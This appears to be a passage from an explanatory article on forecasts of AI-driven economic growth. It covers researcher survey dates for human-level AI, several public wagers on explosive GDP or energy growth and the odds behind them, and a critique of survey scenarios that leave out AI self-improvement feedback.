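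Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have also shifted. Chow and colleagues cite surveys from 2018 and 2022 in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was around 2060. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 researchers, published in 2024, in which the median was 2047.

### Bets on explosive growth

In August 2026 Moll backed his doubts about double-digit growth with a bet. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from that peak excludes a rebound from a recession. The bettors will not count AI systems as people, even if official statistics do.

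Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario might not meet the threshold by 2030. GDP grows by 15.4% in that scenario, but if the population grew by 0.5%, GDP per person would rise by only 14.8%.

At odds of four to one, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so Moll should think it less likely than that and MacAskill more likely. But as in the interest-rate argument, the winnings would matter less to people if such growth made everyone much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much in that world, both sides would break even at a chance of one in three. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, which might need money most in such a world. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine.

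Older bets have later deadlines. *Explosive Growth Bet*, on the blog Bet On It, describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The energy condition could catch a robot boom that GDP statistics missed. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes the blog, expects to lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI but is willing to bet against him again on growth. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another bet, in which Caplan, who is also the judge, staked $5,000 that AI will not drastically change the world economy by the end of 2044.

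### Forecasts that leave out the feedback

None of these bets depends on whether growth speeds up because of cheap chips and reinvested profits or because of runaway progress in AI research. Interest rates reflect expectations of growth from either cause, as well as fear of extinction. A correct forecast of 3% or 30% growth would therefore be weak evidence about which model of human-level AI was right.

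In the survey's rapid scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenario does not specify whether AI keeps improving itself, although that pace sounds like strong intelligence feedback. If the economists assumed strong feedback, they would presumably predict even less than 3.5% without it. A more useful survey would describe human-level AI available at a stated price, specify how fast that price falls, and ask economists to forecast growth in each of the next 20 years.
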